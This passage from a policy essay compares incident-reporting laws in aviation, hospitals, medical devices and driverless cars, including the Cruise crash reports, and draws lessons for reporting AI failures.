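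NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. The FAA has also built other channels, and Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, including dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants. Learning how a hospital's AI system fails might similarly require separate channels for nurses and for the engineers who set alert thresholds, because they see different parts of the same failure.

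NASA's system would transfer only partly to AI incidents. It excludes accidents, so NASA mostly receives reports of events in which nobody was badly hurt. A copy of the scheme would cover the hospital's near miss in May but not the June patient. The waiver also does not prevent lawsuits. Pilots who make an altitude mistake are seldom sued, so this matters little to them, but it matters a great deal to a hospital.

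Removing identities is also harder in AI incident reports than in aviation reports. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so an account of an altitude mistake could have come from any of them. If only three hospitals use a certain sepsis model and one changed its threshold in March, a report that mentions the change identifies the hospital to anyone who knows the product. Leaving out the change would protect the nurse who filed the report, but it would also remove the most useful fact.

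### The European Union requires reports and protects them

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied to civil aviation since November 2015, comes close to combining a legal duty with protection for those who comply. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other listed staff must report specified events that may pose a significant safety risk, normally within 72 hours. Their employers then have 72 hours to notify the authority. Staff can report other events voluntarily. Employers must analyse the reports they receive and, if they find an actual or potential risk, send the authority preliminary results within 30 days.

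In return, the regulation limits how authorities and employers can use the reports. Member states may not bring proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach that they know about only because someone reported it, although national criminal law can override this. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. Neither protection applies in cases of wilful misconduct, or when someone has severely disregarded an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional responsibility.

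The regulation calls this approach "just culture", a term from safety research for a workplace that doesn't punish people for honest mistakes in keeping with their training and experience, but does punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The sepsis nurse, who had a clinical reason to distrust the alert, would probably be protected, while a nurse who muted every alert in order to sleep would not. Many cases are harder, and a nurse deciding what to write in a report has to guess how a manager or prosecutor will later classify the conduct. The regulation requires employers to adopt internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives, so people can at least learn the rules before an incident happens.

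Denmark had tried a similar combination earlier. A 2001 law made aviation reporting compulsory and confidential, and protected staff who reported. Danish air traffic controllers, who had been filing about 15 reports a year, filed more than 900 in the first year. The number of actual incidents could not plausibly have risen that much. But the law introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the increase, and the new system also collected many minor events that controllers hadn't previously needed to report. The effects of the EU regulation are hard to separate for the same reason, since it also combines a duty to report with confidentiality and protection for those who do.

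Confidentiality limits what the public can learn about safety. A Dutch broadcaster asked for information about safety reports on Ukrainian airspace from the period before a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 there in 2014. In January 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation's confidentiality rules covered this information. People outside aviation may have to trust that the authorities have learned from the reports they hold.

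### Why more reports don't mean more danger, or less

The number of reports alone can't show whether an AI reporting law is working, because it depends on both how many failures occur and what share of them people report. Suppose a hospital's sepsis software fails 100 times in a year and staff report 10 of the failures. The next year the hospital improves the software and promises not to punish anyone, and staff report 20 of 80 failures. Reports have doubled while patients have become safer. Reports would also have doubled if the software had failed 200 times and staff had still reported a tenth of the failures.

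People also report more when they think they are more likely to be caught. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically alerted supervisors when aircraft flew too close together. Pilots, who now had more reason to want the waiver, sent NASA more reports of altitude mistakes. Somebody looking only at the count might have concluded that pilots were becoming careless. An AI system that logs every override could similarly lead nurses to report more.

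NASA warns that its reports are not a representative sample and that their number gives only a minimum for how often something happens. Several people may report the same event, while other events go unreported. The reports are useful for showing that a kind of failure exists and how people came to make the mistake. For example, a single detailed account of a confusing alert can justify fixing it, regardless of how many similar reports there are.

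Measuring whether a protection works requires a second source of data that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The OIG's reviewers searched patients' records for harm and then checked what the hospitals had recorded. A regulator could do the same for AI by drawing random samples of cases from the software's logs before and after a new protection took effect. Clinicians would identify the failures in each sample, and the regulator would compare the share that staff had reported.

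## What happens when hospitals must report harm?

Legislators can also require hospitals to report harm, either to an authority, which can warn other hospitals, or to the injured patient, who can sue. A confidential report to an authority barely changes the chance that the hospital will pay damages, but honestly explaining the harm to a patient who suspected nothing can raise that chance from almost zero. Pennsylvania requires both kinds of report, while England's best-known law on the subject, the duty of candour, concentrates on telling the patient.

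### Pennsylvania: a report and a letter

Pennsylvania passed its reporting law in 2002, and hospitals had to start reporting on June 28, 2004, according to the Patient Safety Authority's *Reporting Requirements*. The law distinguishes a "serious event", in which care unexpectedly injures a patient who then needs further treatment, from an "incident", a near miss that could have injured a patient but didn't. Hospitals must report both to the Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that analyses the reports and can't punish anyone. They must also report serious events to the state health department, which licenses them. Hospitals must tell the patient about a serious event in writing within seven days, but the letter doesn't count as an admission of liability.

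In the sepsis case, the hospital would report the May near miss as an incident. The June patient's injury would be a serious event, but if the staff attributed the kidney failure to the infection, the hospital would not report it to the authority or send the patient a letter.

The health department can fine a hospital $1,000 a day for failing to report a serious event or notify the patient. In the earlier example with $1 million in damages, the concealment penalty had to exceed $3 million before the operator gained by reporting. A hospital would have to hide the event for more than eight years before its fines reached that amount. Licensing trouble and bad publicity add to the penalty, but the fine alone gives a hospital little reason to notify the patient.

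Pennsylvania nevertheless received 326,672 reports in 2025, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). Hospitals filed 32.0 reports for every 1,000 days that patients spent in them. Incidents made up 96.0% of the total, and the other 4.0%, about 13,000 reports, were serious events. One reason for the volume is that the law is broad. The Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* describes Pennsylvania as the only state that requires reports of all safety events, however minor. Another reason may be that hospitals don't have to write to patients about incidents. Each serious event should have led to a letter, but the counts don't show whether it did, or how many serious events hospitals classified as incidents to avoid writing one.

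The trend is just as hard to interpret. When reports rose 9.5% in 2024, the authority's director welcomed the increase as a sign of a culture that supports safety, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania’s patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. In 2025 the total rose another 3.6%, but the preliminary rate for hospitals fell slightly. (The total is based on when events were reported, while the rate is based on when they happened.) Kepner and Jones caution that such changes may come from variation in reporting, and that readers need to consider each facility's circumstances. A statewide rate of 32 reports per 1,000 patient days could be the average of two hospitals of the same size, one with a rate of 60 and the other with a rate of four.

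HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* used medical records to identify harm to a national sample of Medicare patients in October 2008, when about half the states had reporting systems. Of all the harm events, state rules required hospitals to report an estimated 12%, and hospitals reported 1%. In most of the unreported cases, the hospital's own incident system had missed the event, so the federal auditors concluded that hospitals were failing to notice harm more than they were choosing to hide it.

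HHS OIG's later audit, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examines 94 events that hospitals had already recorded internally. Medicare or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. Fifteen is a tiny sample, and staff may not have known the rules, but they can't have overlooked events that their hospitals had recorded. HHS OIG recommended that hospital inspectors give priority to Medicare's requirement that hospitals track and reduce harm. The agency that runs Medicare neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and it was closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

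### England: an explanation and an apology

In *Duty of Candour in Health and Social Care*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Caulfield (2024) explains that the duty has applied to National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run most English hospitals, since 2014 and to other regulated health and care organisations since 2015. When care appears to have caused death or more than minor harm that nobody intended or expected, the trust must tell the patient or family in person as soon as it reasonably can. It must give a true account of everything it knows so far, say what it will investigate, apologise, and then confirm all this in writing.

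English law doesn't treat an apology by itself as an admission of negligence, but a patient can use the facts in the explanation to build a claim. If the sepsis case happened in England, the family would hear about the 7 p.m. alert as soon as the trust connected it with the injury, and should later receive any findings about the threshold from the investigation. The forty other hospitals with the same software would learn nothing from that conversation, and England collects reports for national learning through a separate system.

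The Care Quality Commission, which regulates English healthcare, can prosecute a trust that doesn't notify a patient, but the maximum fine is £2,500. In 2019 the regulator issued a fixed penalty of £1,250 to a trust in Bradford. The first prosecution came in 2020, when a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth £1,600 and ordered it to pay nearly £11,000 in costs. Trusts probably worry more about a bad inspection report than about any of these sums. Doctors and nurses also have their own professional duty to be candid.

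Official reviews suggest that many patients still don't get a proper explanation. The health service ombudsman said an investigation into avoidable deaths had found that trusts don't always follow the duty (Eye News, *Ombudsman comments on government announcement of duty of candour review*, 2023). In 2024 the government asked patients and staff for evidence. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports that patients and families were generally more critical of the duty than professionals were, and that some patients didn't know they had a right to documents or an apology. Respondents were not a random sample, and people with a grievance had more reason to reply. But patients who don't know about the duty can't complain that a hospital has broken it. The government was still working on its final response in March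 2025, Dalton told Parliament (*Duty of Candour Review*, 2025).

### What hospital executives expected

Hospital leaders have long argued that compulsory reporting backfires if the reports become public. Weissman, Annas and colleagues (2005), in *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, put the question to chief executives and other senior managers. HealthDay describes interviews in 2002 and 2003 with leaders of 203 hospitals in six states, two for each kind of law:

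- Massachusetts and Colorado required reports and released some of the information to the public.
- Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential.
- Georgia and Texas had no compulsory system at the time.

*Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals* found that more than two-thirds of hospital leaders said a compulsory system without confidentiality discourages staff from reporting incidents even inside the hospital. Roughly three-quarters said it encourages lawsuits, and a similar share thought it would have no effect on patient safety or would harm it. Leaders in the states with confidential systems were also more likely to say they would report certain incidents.

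These are expectations, and executives who wanted to avoid bad publicity for their hospitals had a reason to voice them. Weissman and colleagues didn't count reports or lawsuits under the different laws. The answers about reporting look especially optimistic. More than 90% of the leaders said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but an audit of patients' records from 2008 found that hospitals reported about one in twelve of the events that state law covered. The audit included less serious harm, and the executives may have sincerely intended to report all the harm they heard about, but they never heard about most of it.

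### The duty to report device failures

American law already requires some deployers to report failures of products made by other companies. Manufacturers of medical devices have had to report to the FDA since 1984. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the duty to "user facilities", which include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient surgery centres but not doctors' offices.

Under the U.S. Code, a hospital must report when it has information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death or serious injury. According to JD Supra, the hospital doesn't have to determine whether the device malfunctioned. Mistakes in using a device can count too. The hospital has ten working days to report after any of its medical staff learns of the problem at work, even if no one tells management. The U.S. Code prohibits both failing to report and filing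 a materially false report.

| | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tells the FDA, usually within 30 calendar days |
| Serious injury | Tells the manufacturer within 10 working days, or the FDA if it can't identify the manufacturer | Tells the FDA, usually within 30 calendar days |
| Malfunction that injured nobody | No duty | Tells the FDA if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone |
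| Use of the report in a private lawsuit | Forbidden, unless the reporter knew it was false | Often allowed, to show what the company knew |

The hospital also sends the FDA a yearly summary of its reports.

If the FDA regulates the sepsis software as a device, the hospital would have to tell the provider about the June patient within ten working days, because permanent kidney failure is a serious injury. The provider would then have to consider whether to file its own report with the FDA. The hospital wouldn't have to report the near miss in May. If the FDA doesn't regulate the software, the hospital may have no duty to tell the provider anything.

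### Who can use a device report in court?

The 1990 Act also protected hospitals that filed reports. Under 21 U.S.C. 360i(b)(3), nobody may use such a report, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil case between private parties unless whoever made it knew that it contained false information. The rule covers reports by hospitals, their staff, and doctors who report voluntarily. The FDA must also keep the hospital's name confidential, although it may disclose the name to the manufacturer, other federal officials, and congressional committees, or in an enforcement case.

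*The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* (Brazil, Marshall and Abracen, 2001) describes how courts first applied the ban on using hospitals' compulsory reports in civil litigation. In *Adcox v. Medtronic*, a patient with a pacemaker asked the manufacturer for reports about similar devices. The judge held that the ban extended to discovery, so the patient's lawyers couldn't even read the hospitals' reports. In *In re Medtronic*, a trial judge had ordered the company to write to 4,000 patients whose cases had led to reports. A federal appeals court cancelled the order after the government argued that the statute forbade it.

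This rule is stronger than ordinary inadmissibility, and it treats the hospital and the provider more fairly than a rule that protects only the report's author. Neither can use the hospital's report against the other, whether to blame the nurse or the software. But the rule protects only the report to the FDA or the manufacturer, not the software's logs or the report the nurse wrote for the hospital that night. Regulators and prosecutors can still use the device report, because the rule applies only to private civil cases.

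Manufacturers don't have this protection. In *Worsham v. A.H. Robins* (1984), a woman who had needed a hysterectomy sued the maker of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Her lawyers showed the jury ten of the company's reports about the device to prove that the company knew of the danger and should have warned her. The jury awarded $3.5 million, which was later reduced to $1 million. Brazil and colleagues also cite a case in which the judge was willing to let the jury see reports when it set punitive damages, and another in which an expert witness based an opinion on reports about a drug.

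A separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Safety report disclaimers* section, gives manufacturers some help. It provides that a safety report isn't necessarily an admission that the product caused harm, and that the company may deny that it is one. The company may still have to explain to a jury why it received ten reports and didn't warn anybody. But not reporting is also risky, because a manufacturer's best defence to a failure-to-warn claim is often that it didn't know of the danger. Brazil and colleagues note that this defence is hard to maintain if the company received complaints and didn't pass them on.

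A hospital's report therefore gives the provider of the sepsis software information it needs to fix the model, but knowing about the problem also creates a duty to report and perhaps a duty to warn. A provider that worries mainly about lawsuits may not try very hard to collect these reports from its customers.

### Did the duty and the protection work?

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, measured how often hospitals reported device problems before they had any duty to report them. For *Medical Devices* (1986), it asked a national sample of community hospitals about significant problems with ten kinds of device during 1984. About 9% of the problems had injured someone, and 37% could have caused death or serious injury. Hospitals had reported about half of the problems to someone outside the hospital, mostly by word of mouth, and 99% never reached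 the FDA.

According to GAO, hospitals took steps to prevent the problems from recurring in 85% of cases, but a hospital can fix a problem without other hospitals learning of it. About half of the health professionals in the survey didn't know that the FDA had a reporting system. Respondents were more likely to report a design flaw to an outside organisation than an error in using the device. Fear of blame could explain this, but so could the fact that a manufacturer can do more about a design flaw than about a user's error.

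Hospitals' legal duty to report harm took effect in late 1991. The Congressional Budget Office had forecast about 40,000 extra reports a year, but GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that the FDA received about 3,200 a year from hospitals and similar facilities between 1992 and 1995. Over the same period, these facilities reported 978 deaths and manufacturers reported 5,976.

The gap of nearly 5,000 deaths is only a rough guide to how many deaths hospitals failed to report. Manufacturers had to pass on reports from health professionals even when they believed the device wasn't responsible, while hospitals had to report only deaths to which a device might have contributed. The total is also low partly because the law has hospitals send most injury reports to the manufacturer. Manufacturers' reports rose almost fourfold between 1987–1990 and 1991–1994, and some of the increase may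 have come from hospitals. But the FDA didn't record where manufacturers got their information, and breast implants alone accounted for nearly a third of manufacturers' reports in 1992–1994.

At least 57% of hospitals' reports weren't required by law. Most of these were about malfunctions, or about injuries that the hospitals should have reported to the manufacturer instead. Of the death and injury reports that the law did require, 40% arrived late. Nearly half of all the reports left out what had happened to the patient.

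GAO gives several explanations. The FDA didn't issue final rules until December 1995, and in a 1993 survey of 468 facilities in three states, only 46% knew about the requirements. FDA officials and medical representatives also told the auditors that staff worried about liability, particularly when a user's error was involved. Congress had barred private litigants from using the reports several years earlier, but perhaps staff hadn't heard of the protection, or they understood that it wouldn't cover their hospital's own records or save them from discipline. Filing also brought little visible benefit. The FDA let almost 50,000 malfunction reports from manufacturers wait for nearly two years, and hospitals told GAO that they didn't know what the agency did with their reports.

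Later checks found similar problems. In 2007, hospitals and nursing homes sent 39% of their death and injury reports to the FDA late, according to HealthLeaders. In December 2015, the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals where it already knew of safety problems with certain devices. KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths Linked* reports that 12 of them, including some of the country's most famous, had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly. At Massachusetts General Hospital, inspectors found delays of 10 and 18 months in reporting two deaths.

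The FDA published the violations but planned no further action against the hospitals. Its device chief, Jeffrey Shuren, wrote that staff often didn't know the rules, and acknowledged that the agency hadn't enforced universal reporting, as Healthcare Finance News reports. In 1997, Congress had weakened the case for enforcement by telling the FDA to replace universal reporting with reports from a representative sample of facilities. The FDA never completed the change, so the duty still applies to every hospital.

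Nobody repeated the 1984 survey after the duty began, so we can't tell how far the share of problems reaching the FDA rose from 1%. Hospitals clearly filed more reports than before, but far fewer than Congress had expected. American hospitals have never had a well-enforced duty or a well-known legal protection, so their record doesn't show how well the two would work together. It does show that legislators can't assume a nurse will report just because a statute makes reporting compulsory and legally safe. The nurse also has to know about the duty, recognise that the device may have contributed to the harm, and expect somebody to read the report.

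### What the FDA's database shows about AI devices

The FDA puts device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched it for reports on 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023, or little more than one per device on average.

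Most of the reports concern two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor with a smartphone app (275). Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but their own breakdown attributes only 82% to the four largest product types. The reports are highly concentrated by either figure. These counts don't show that the two products are dangerous, because their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting and the database doesn't record how often anyone uses a device.

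Many of the reports contain little information about AI. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. Both deaths in the sample involved users of that monitor, and neither report linked the death to the device. Another report describes heart-scan software that wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The company investigated and blamed an analyst, not the software. None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general.

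The FDA's form asks whether a device malfunctioned and whether somebody was hurt. Babic and colleagues argue that several typical AI failures don't fit those questions:

- **Changing patients.** A model may become less accurate because a hospital starts treating different people, for example after opening a cancer ward. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- **Changing relationships.** The same vital signs may stop predicting sepsis as well as they used to, perhaps because doctors have adopted a new treatment. This is concept drift.
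- **Uneven accuracy.** A model can perform well on average and badly for one age group or ethnic group.
- **Miscalibration.** Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The model is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because an 80% chance leaves a 20% chance of being healthy.
- **Uselessness.** Doctors may ignore a tool that doesn't help them, and nobody thinks of that as a reportable event.

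A hospital could comply with the device-reporting law and never report any of these failures, because they show up only when someone compares many patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in their training data and in the conditions where hospitals use their devices. These updates would reveal some of the drift, but they wouldn't include the alert threshold that one hospital raised in March unless the hospital told the manufacturer, so deployers would need to contribute to the updates as well.

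A larger study suggests that problems with how people use AI devices deserve particular attention. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024, using MAUDE and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them. Reports or notices described usage problems with 31 devices, 12 of which had been recalled. After adjustment for other factors, usage problems were associated with about three times the risk of recall, though the plausible range runs from no effect to more than ten times the risk.

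Ren and colleagues found no report or notice in either source for 826 of the 903 devices, though they may have missed some because they searched by product and company name. Of those 826 devices, 22 were later recalled, just over half of all the recalls in the study. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that an AI device is safe.

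## What have compulsory crash reports from driverless-car operators shown?

Driverless cars have their own reporting rule, whereas hospitals report problems with AI devices under rules that Congress and the FDA wrote for products such as pacemakers. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order gives them no privilege or penalty waiver in return. It relies on a clear duty, large fines and the difficulty of hiding a crash.

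### Who reports, and when

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules, which took effect on June 16, 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but require a human driver to pay attention throughout. Only manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named must report, so a private owner who crashes while using driver assistance has no duty to report under the order.

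A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A company therefore can't leave out a crash just because the software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. The report is due within five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", or set off an air bag. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes involving these systems by the 15th of the following month, generally if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or if the automated car hit something.

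The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from a customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the allegation, so filing a report doesn't mean conceding that the software was at fault. Triggers such as an air bag going off also leave little room for judgement, whereas hospital staff may disagree about what counts as harm.

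NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company that left ten crashes unreported for 30 days could owe about $8.4 million. The daily maximum is about 28 times Pennsylvania's fine for a hospital that hides a serious event.

NHTSA publishes the reports. A company can ask the agency to withhold only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and confidential parts of the narrative. Anyone, including an injured person's lawyer, can read the rest.

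### The 2025 amendment

The 2025 amendment made the duty lighter in several ways.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Updates | At set intervals, even with nothing new | Only when the company learns something materially new |
| Minor damage involving an automated driving system | Any property damage | Mostly damage over $1,000, or crashes in which the automated car hit something |
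| Level 2 crash whose only serious result was a tow | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Two companies with the same information | Both report | One report is enough |

The consumer group Consumer Reports welcomed NHTSA's decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer requires reports of some crashes and does little about underreporting. NHTSA answers that reports of those crashes had seldom led to any follow-up.

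In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it stood. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency rejected requests to collect near misses because reporting them would add to companies' work. The agency estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare and that the companies, 106 at the time, will together spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting. The order lasts until April 2028, but NHTSA is drafting a permanent regulation.

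### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), developed driverless taxis and ran them in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise later explained that the car had not stayed where it was because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The woman survived with serious injuries.

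The fullest account of the company's response is the investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with California's public utilities commission. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's role but not the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car alone, and executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved after the impact. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day.

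Different audiences got different accounts:

- **NHTSA.** Cruise staff described the crash but not the dragging. The engineering director paused the video at the moment of impact during connection problems and never resumed it. Cruise sent the agency the full 45-second video about two and a half hours later.
- **California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).** Most of the Cruise staff at this meeting remembered playing the full video over a bad connection. The DMV said it saw only part of the crash, and one Cruise employee agreed. An examination of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the matter. Cruise didn't volunteer that the car had dragged the woman.
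- **San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies.** Cruise employees said these officials watched the full video without trouble and discussed the dragging.
- **Journalists.** Cruise showed them a clip that stopped just before its own car hit the woman. It didn't correct its public account after learning what had happened next.

Separately, Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, filed on October 3, omitted the dragging, although the order then in force called for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise had left the reports largely to a paralegal. Before the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and about the woman in particular. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had heard nothing about her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and told NHTSA, "There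 are no updates related to this incident since the original submission". No lawyer appears to have checked the update. On November 3, after pressure from GM, Cruise filed a third report, the first to mention the car's movement after the crash.

The DMV had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, complaining that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The utilities commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty. In September 2024, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

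In November, prosecutors criminally charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise accepted responsibility, paid $500,000 and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets the government revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

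These penalties came to about $2.1 million. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. Losing the permits probably cost the company much more than either. Cruise halted its fleet nationwide, its chief executive left, and it cut nearly a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited the cost and growing competition. Legislators who look only at fines may therefore underestimate how much an operator that needs a licence can lose.

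### Why did Cruise leave out the dragging?

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found strong evidence that public relations distorted the company's account. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege" from the headlines. The head of government affairs wanted regulators to first see a four-second clip that would "establish clear fault of human driver", although there is no evidence that anyone showed it to them. The firm also criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to its disclosure duties (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

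The evidence of poor internal communication is just as strong for the written reports. The misunderstood reply about the woman's condition was an ordinary office mistake that a second reader might have caught. Cruise also sent different people to different briefings, and some of them first learned about the dragging when they watched the video with the officials. But disorganisation can't explain everything. After the DMV suspended the permits, a Cruise lawyer drafted a defence of the first report, arguing that it was only meant to notify NHTSA of the crash. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the requirement for post-crash details.

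There is less direct evidence that Cruise feared a lawsuit. Quinn Emanuel was asked to establish what Cruise had told officials, not to examine the company's legal exposure. Still, an account that stressed the Nissan driver's fault would help Cruise in court as well as in the press.

Cruise seems unlikely to have made a calculated attempt to hide the dragging, at least from regulators. It gave NHTSA the full video on the first day and had little chance of keeping the dragging secret, so a complete report should have been in its interest. The company seems to have been thinking more about the next day's headlines than about its expected liability.

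The investigation is limited as evidence of motive, partly because Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM. The firm didn't interview the regulators, and some former employees declined to speak or didn't respond. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. Smith also thinks Quinn Emanuel was too gentle about Cruise's dealings with the press, and argues that Cruise at some point began intentionally misleading the public.

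Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead regulators, yet the company later accepted responsibility for a crime that requires intent. The two can be reconciled because the charge concerned the written report, while much of the law firm's reasoning about good faith concerned the attempts to play the video. A company may also accept a deferred prosecution because a trial would be slower and riskier. The agreement doesn't establish what any individual intended.

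Every page of Quinn Emanuel's report is labeled "Privileged and Confidential", but Cruise chose to publish it. Prosecutors gave the company credit for doing so, and for sharing other privileged documents under a limited waiver. The report is an unusually detailed public account of an AI operator's reporting failure, and Cruise released it because it had more to gain by cooperating than by keeping the privilege. But Cruise had already lost its permits and was under government investigation by then, and a company whose reporting failure is still undiscovered has much less reason to waive privilege.

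### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, whose driver-assistance systems account for many of the reports under the order. The agency had noticed that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although the order required them within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Many arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to check the cause and extent of the delays, whether other reports were still missing, and whether those it had received were complete.

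This kind of inquiry, called an audit query, examines whether a company has complied, so opening one is not a finding of noncompliance. When NHTSA reviewed its work on the order in July 2026, it mentioned neither the inquiry nor any resulting penalty.

If Tesla's explanation is right, stronger legal protection wouldn't have produced the reports sooner. The company needed working software to identify the crashes and someone to notice that reports had stopped. But outsiders can't easily tell a broken data feed from a decision to delay. NHTSA could spot the lateness because each report includes the date of the crash, but this check works only for crashes the company eventually reports.

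### Why the numbers don't rank operators

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report their total mileage, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the public crash data alone. An operator with 20 crashes over two million miles has five times the crash rate of one with 200 crashes over 100 million miles, but the data would show only that it had a tenth as many crashes. NHTSA declined to add mileage in 2026, explaining that the order is an early-warning system and isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

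Companies' access to crash data also varies. Driverless taxis carry many sensors and cameras and usually record a crash in detail. Some cars with driver assistance automatically send the manufacturer data after a crash, while others send little or nothing, and their manufacturers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains or sues. If two models each crash 100 times, the manufacturer with better data might report 90 crashes and the other 20, making the second model look safer. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive not to look for crashes. The broad definition of notice only partly removes this incentive, since a company can't report a crash it doesn't know about.

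Redactions make the reports harder to interpret. During 2025, Tesla withheld the narratives of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, while Waymo, its largest competitor, generally published its own. Readers could see that a Tesla robotaxi had hit an object, but not how the crash happened. If Cruise had described the dragging in its first report and persuaded NHTSA to keep that passage confidential, the agency would have known about it, but the public might not have. NHTSA tells companies to redact only specific confidential details, and it can reject their confidentiality claims.

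NHTSA also warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash and give different details, so some totals exceed the number of crashes. The 2025 amendment reduced this duplication but also changed which crashes must be reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 could be due to the new rules alone.

### What the duty achieved

Before 2021, NHTSA learned about automated-driving crashes haphazardly, from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems between mid-June and the end of 2025. The agency says its follow-up with companies between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

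NHTSA is judging its own programme here, and some of those recalls might have happened anyway. Even so, the order gave the agency a steady supply of reports that voluntary notice hadn't provided, and it did so without the confidentiality that aviation reporting depends on. The companies had little to gain by staying silent, because a serious crash leaves damaged vehicles, witnesses and often a police report, and NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints.

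Most AI failures leave much less evidence than a car crash. Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to 1,000 people, 300 of whom would have repaid. The bank never finds out which 300, because it didn't lend to them, and the applicants may not know that software made the decision. Doctors at another hospital may discover a missed diagnosis months later and have no reason to ask what an AI system advised. In both cases, someone has to compare many decisions to discover that anything went wrong, and a company that avoids that comparison can truthfully say that it knows of no incident.

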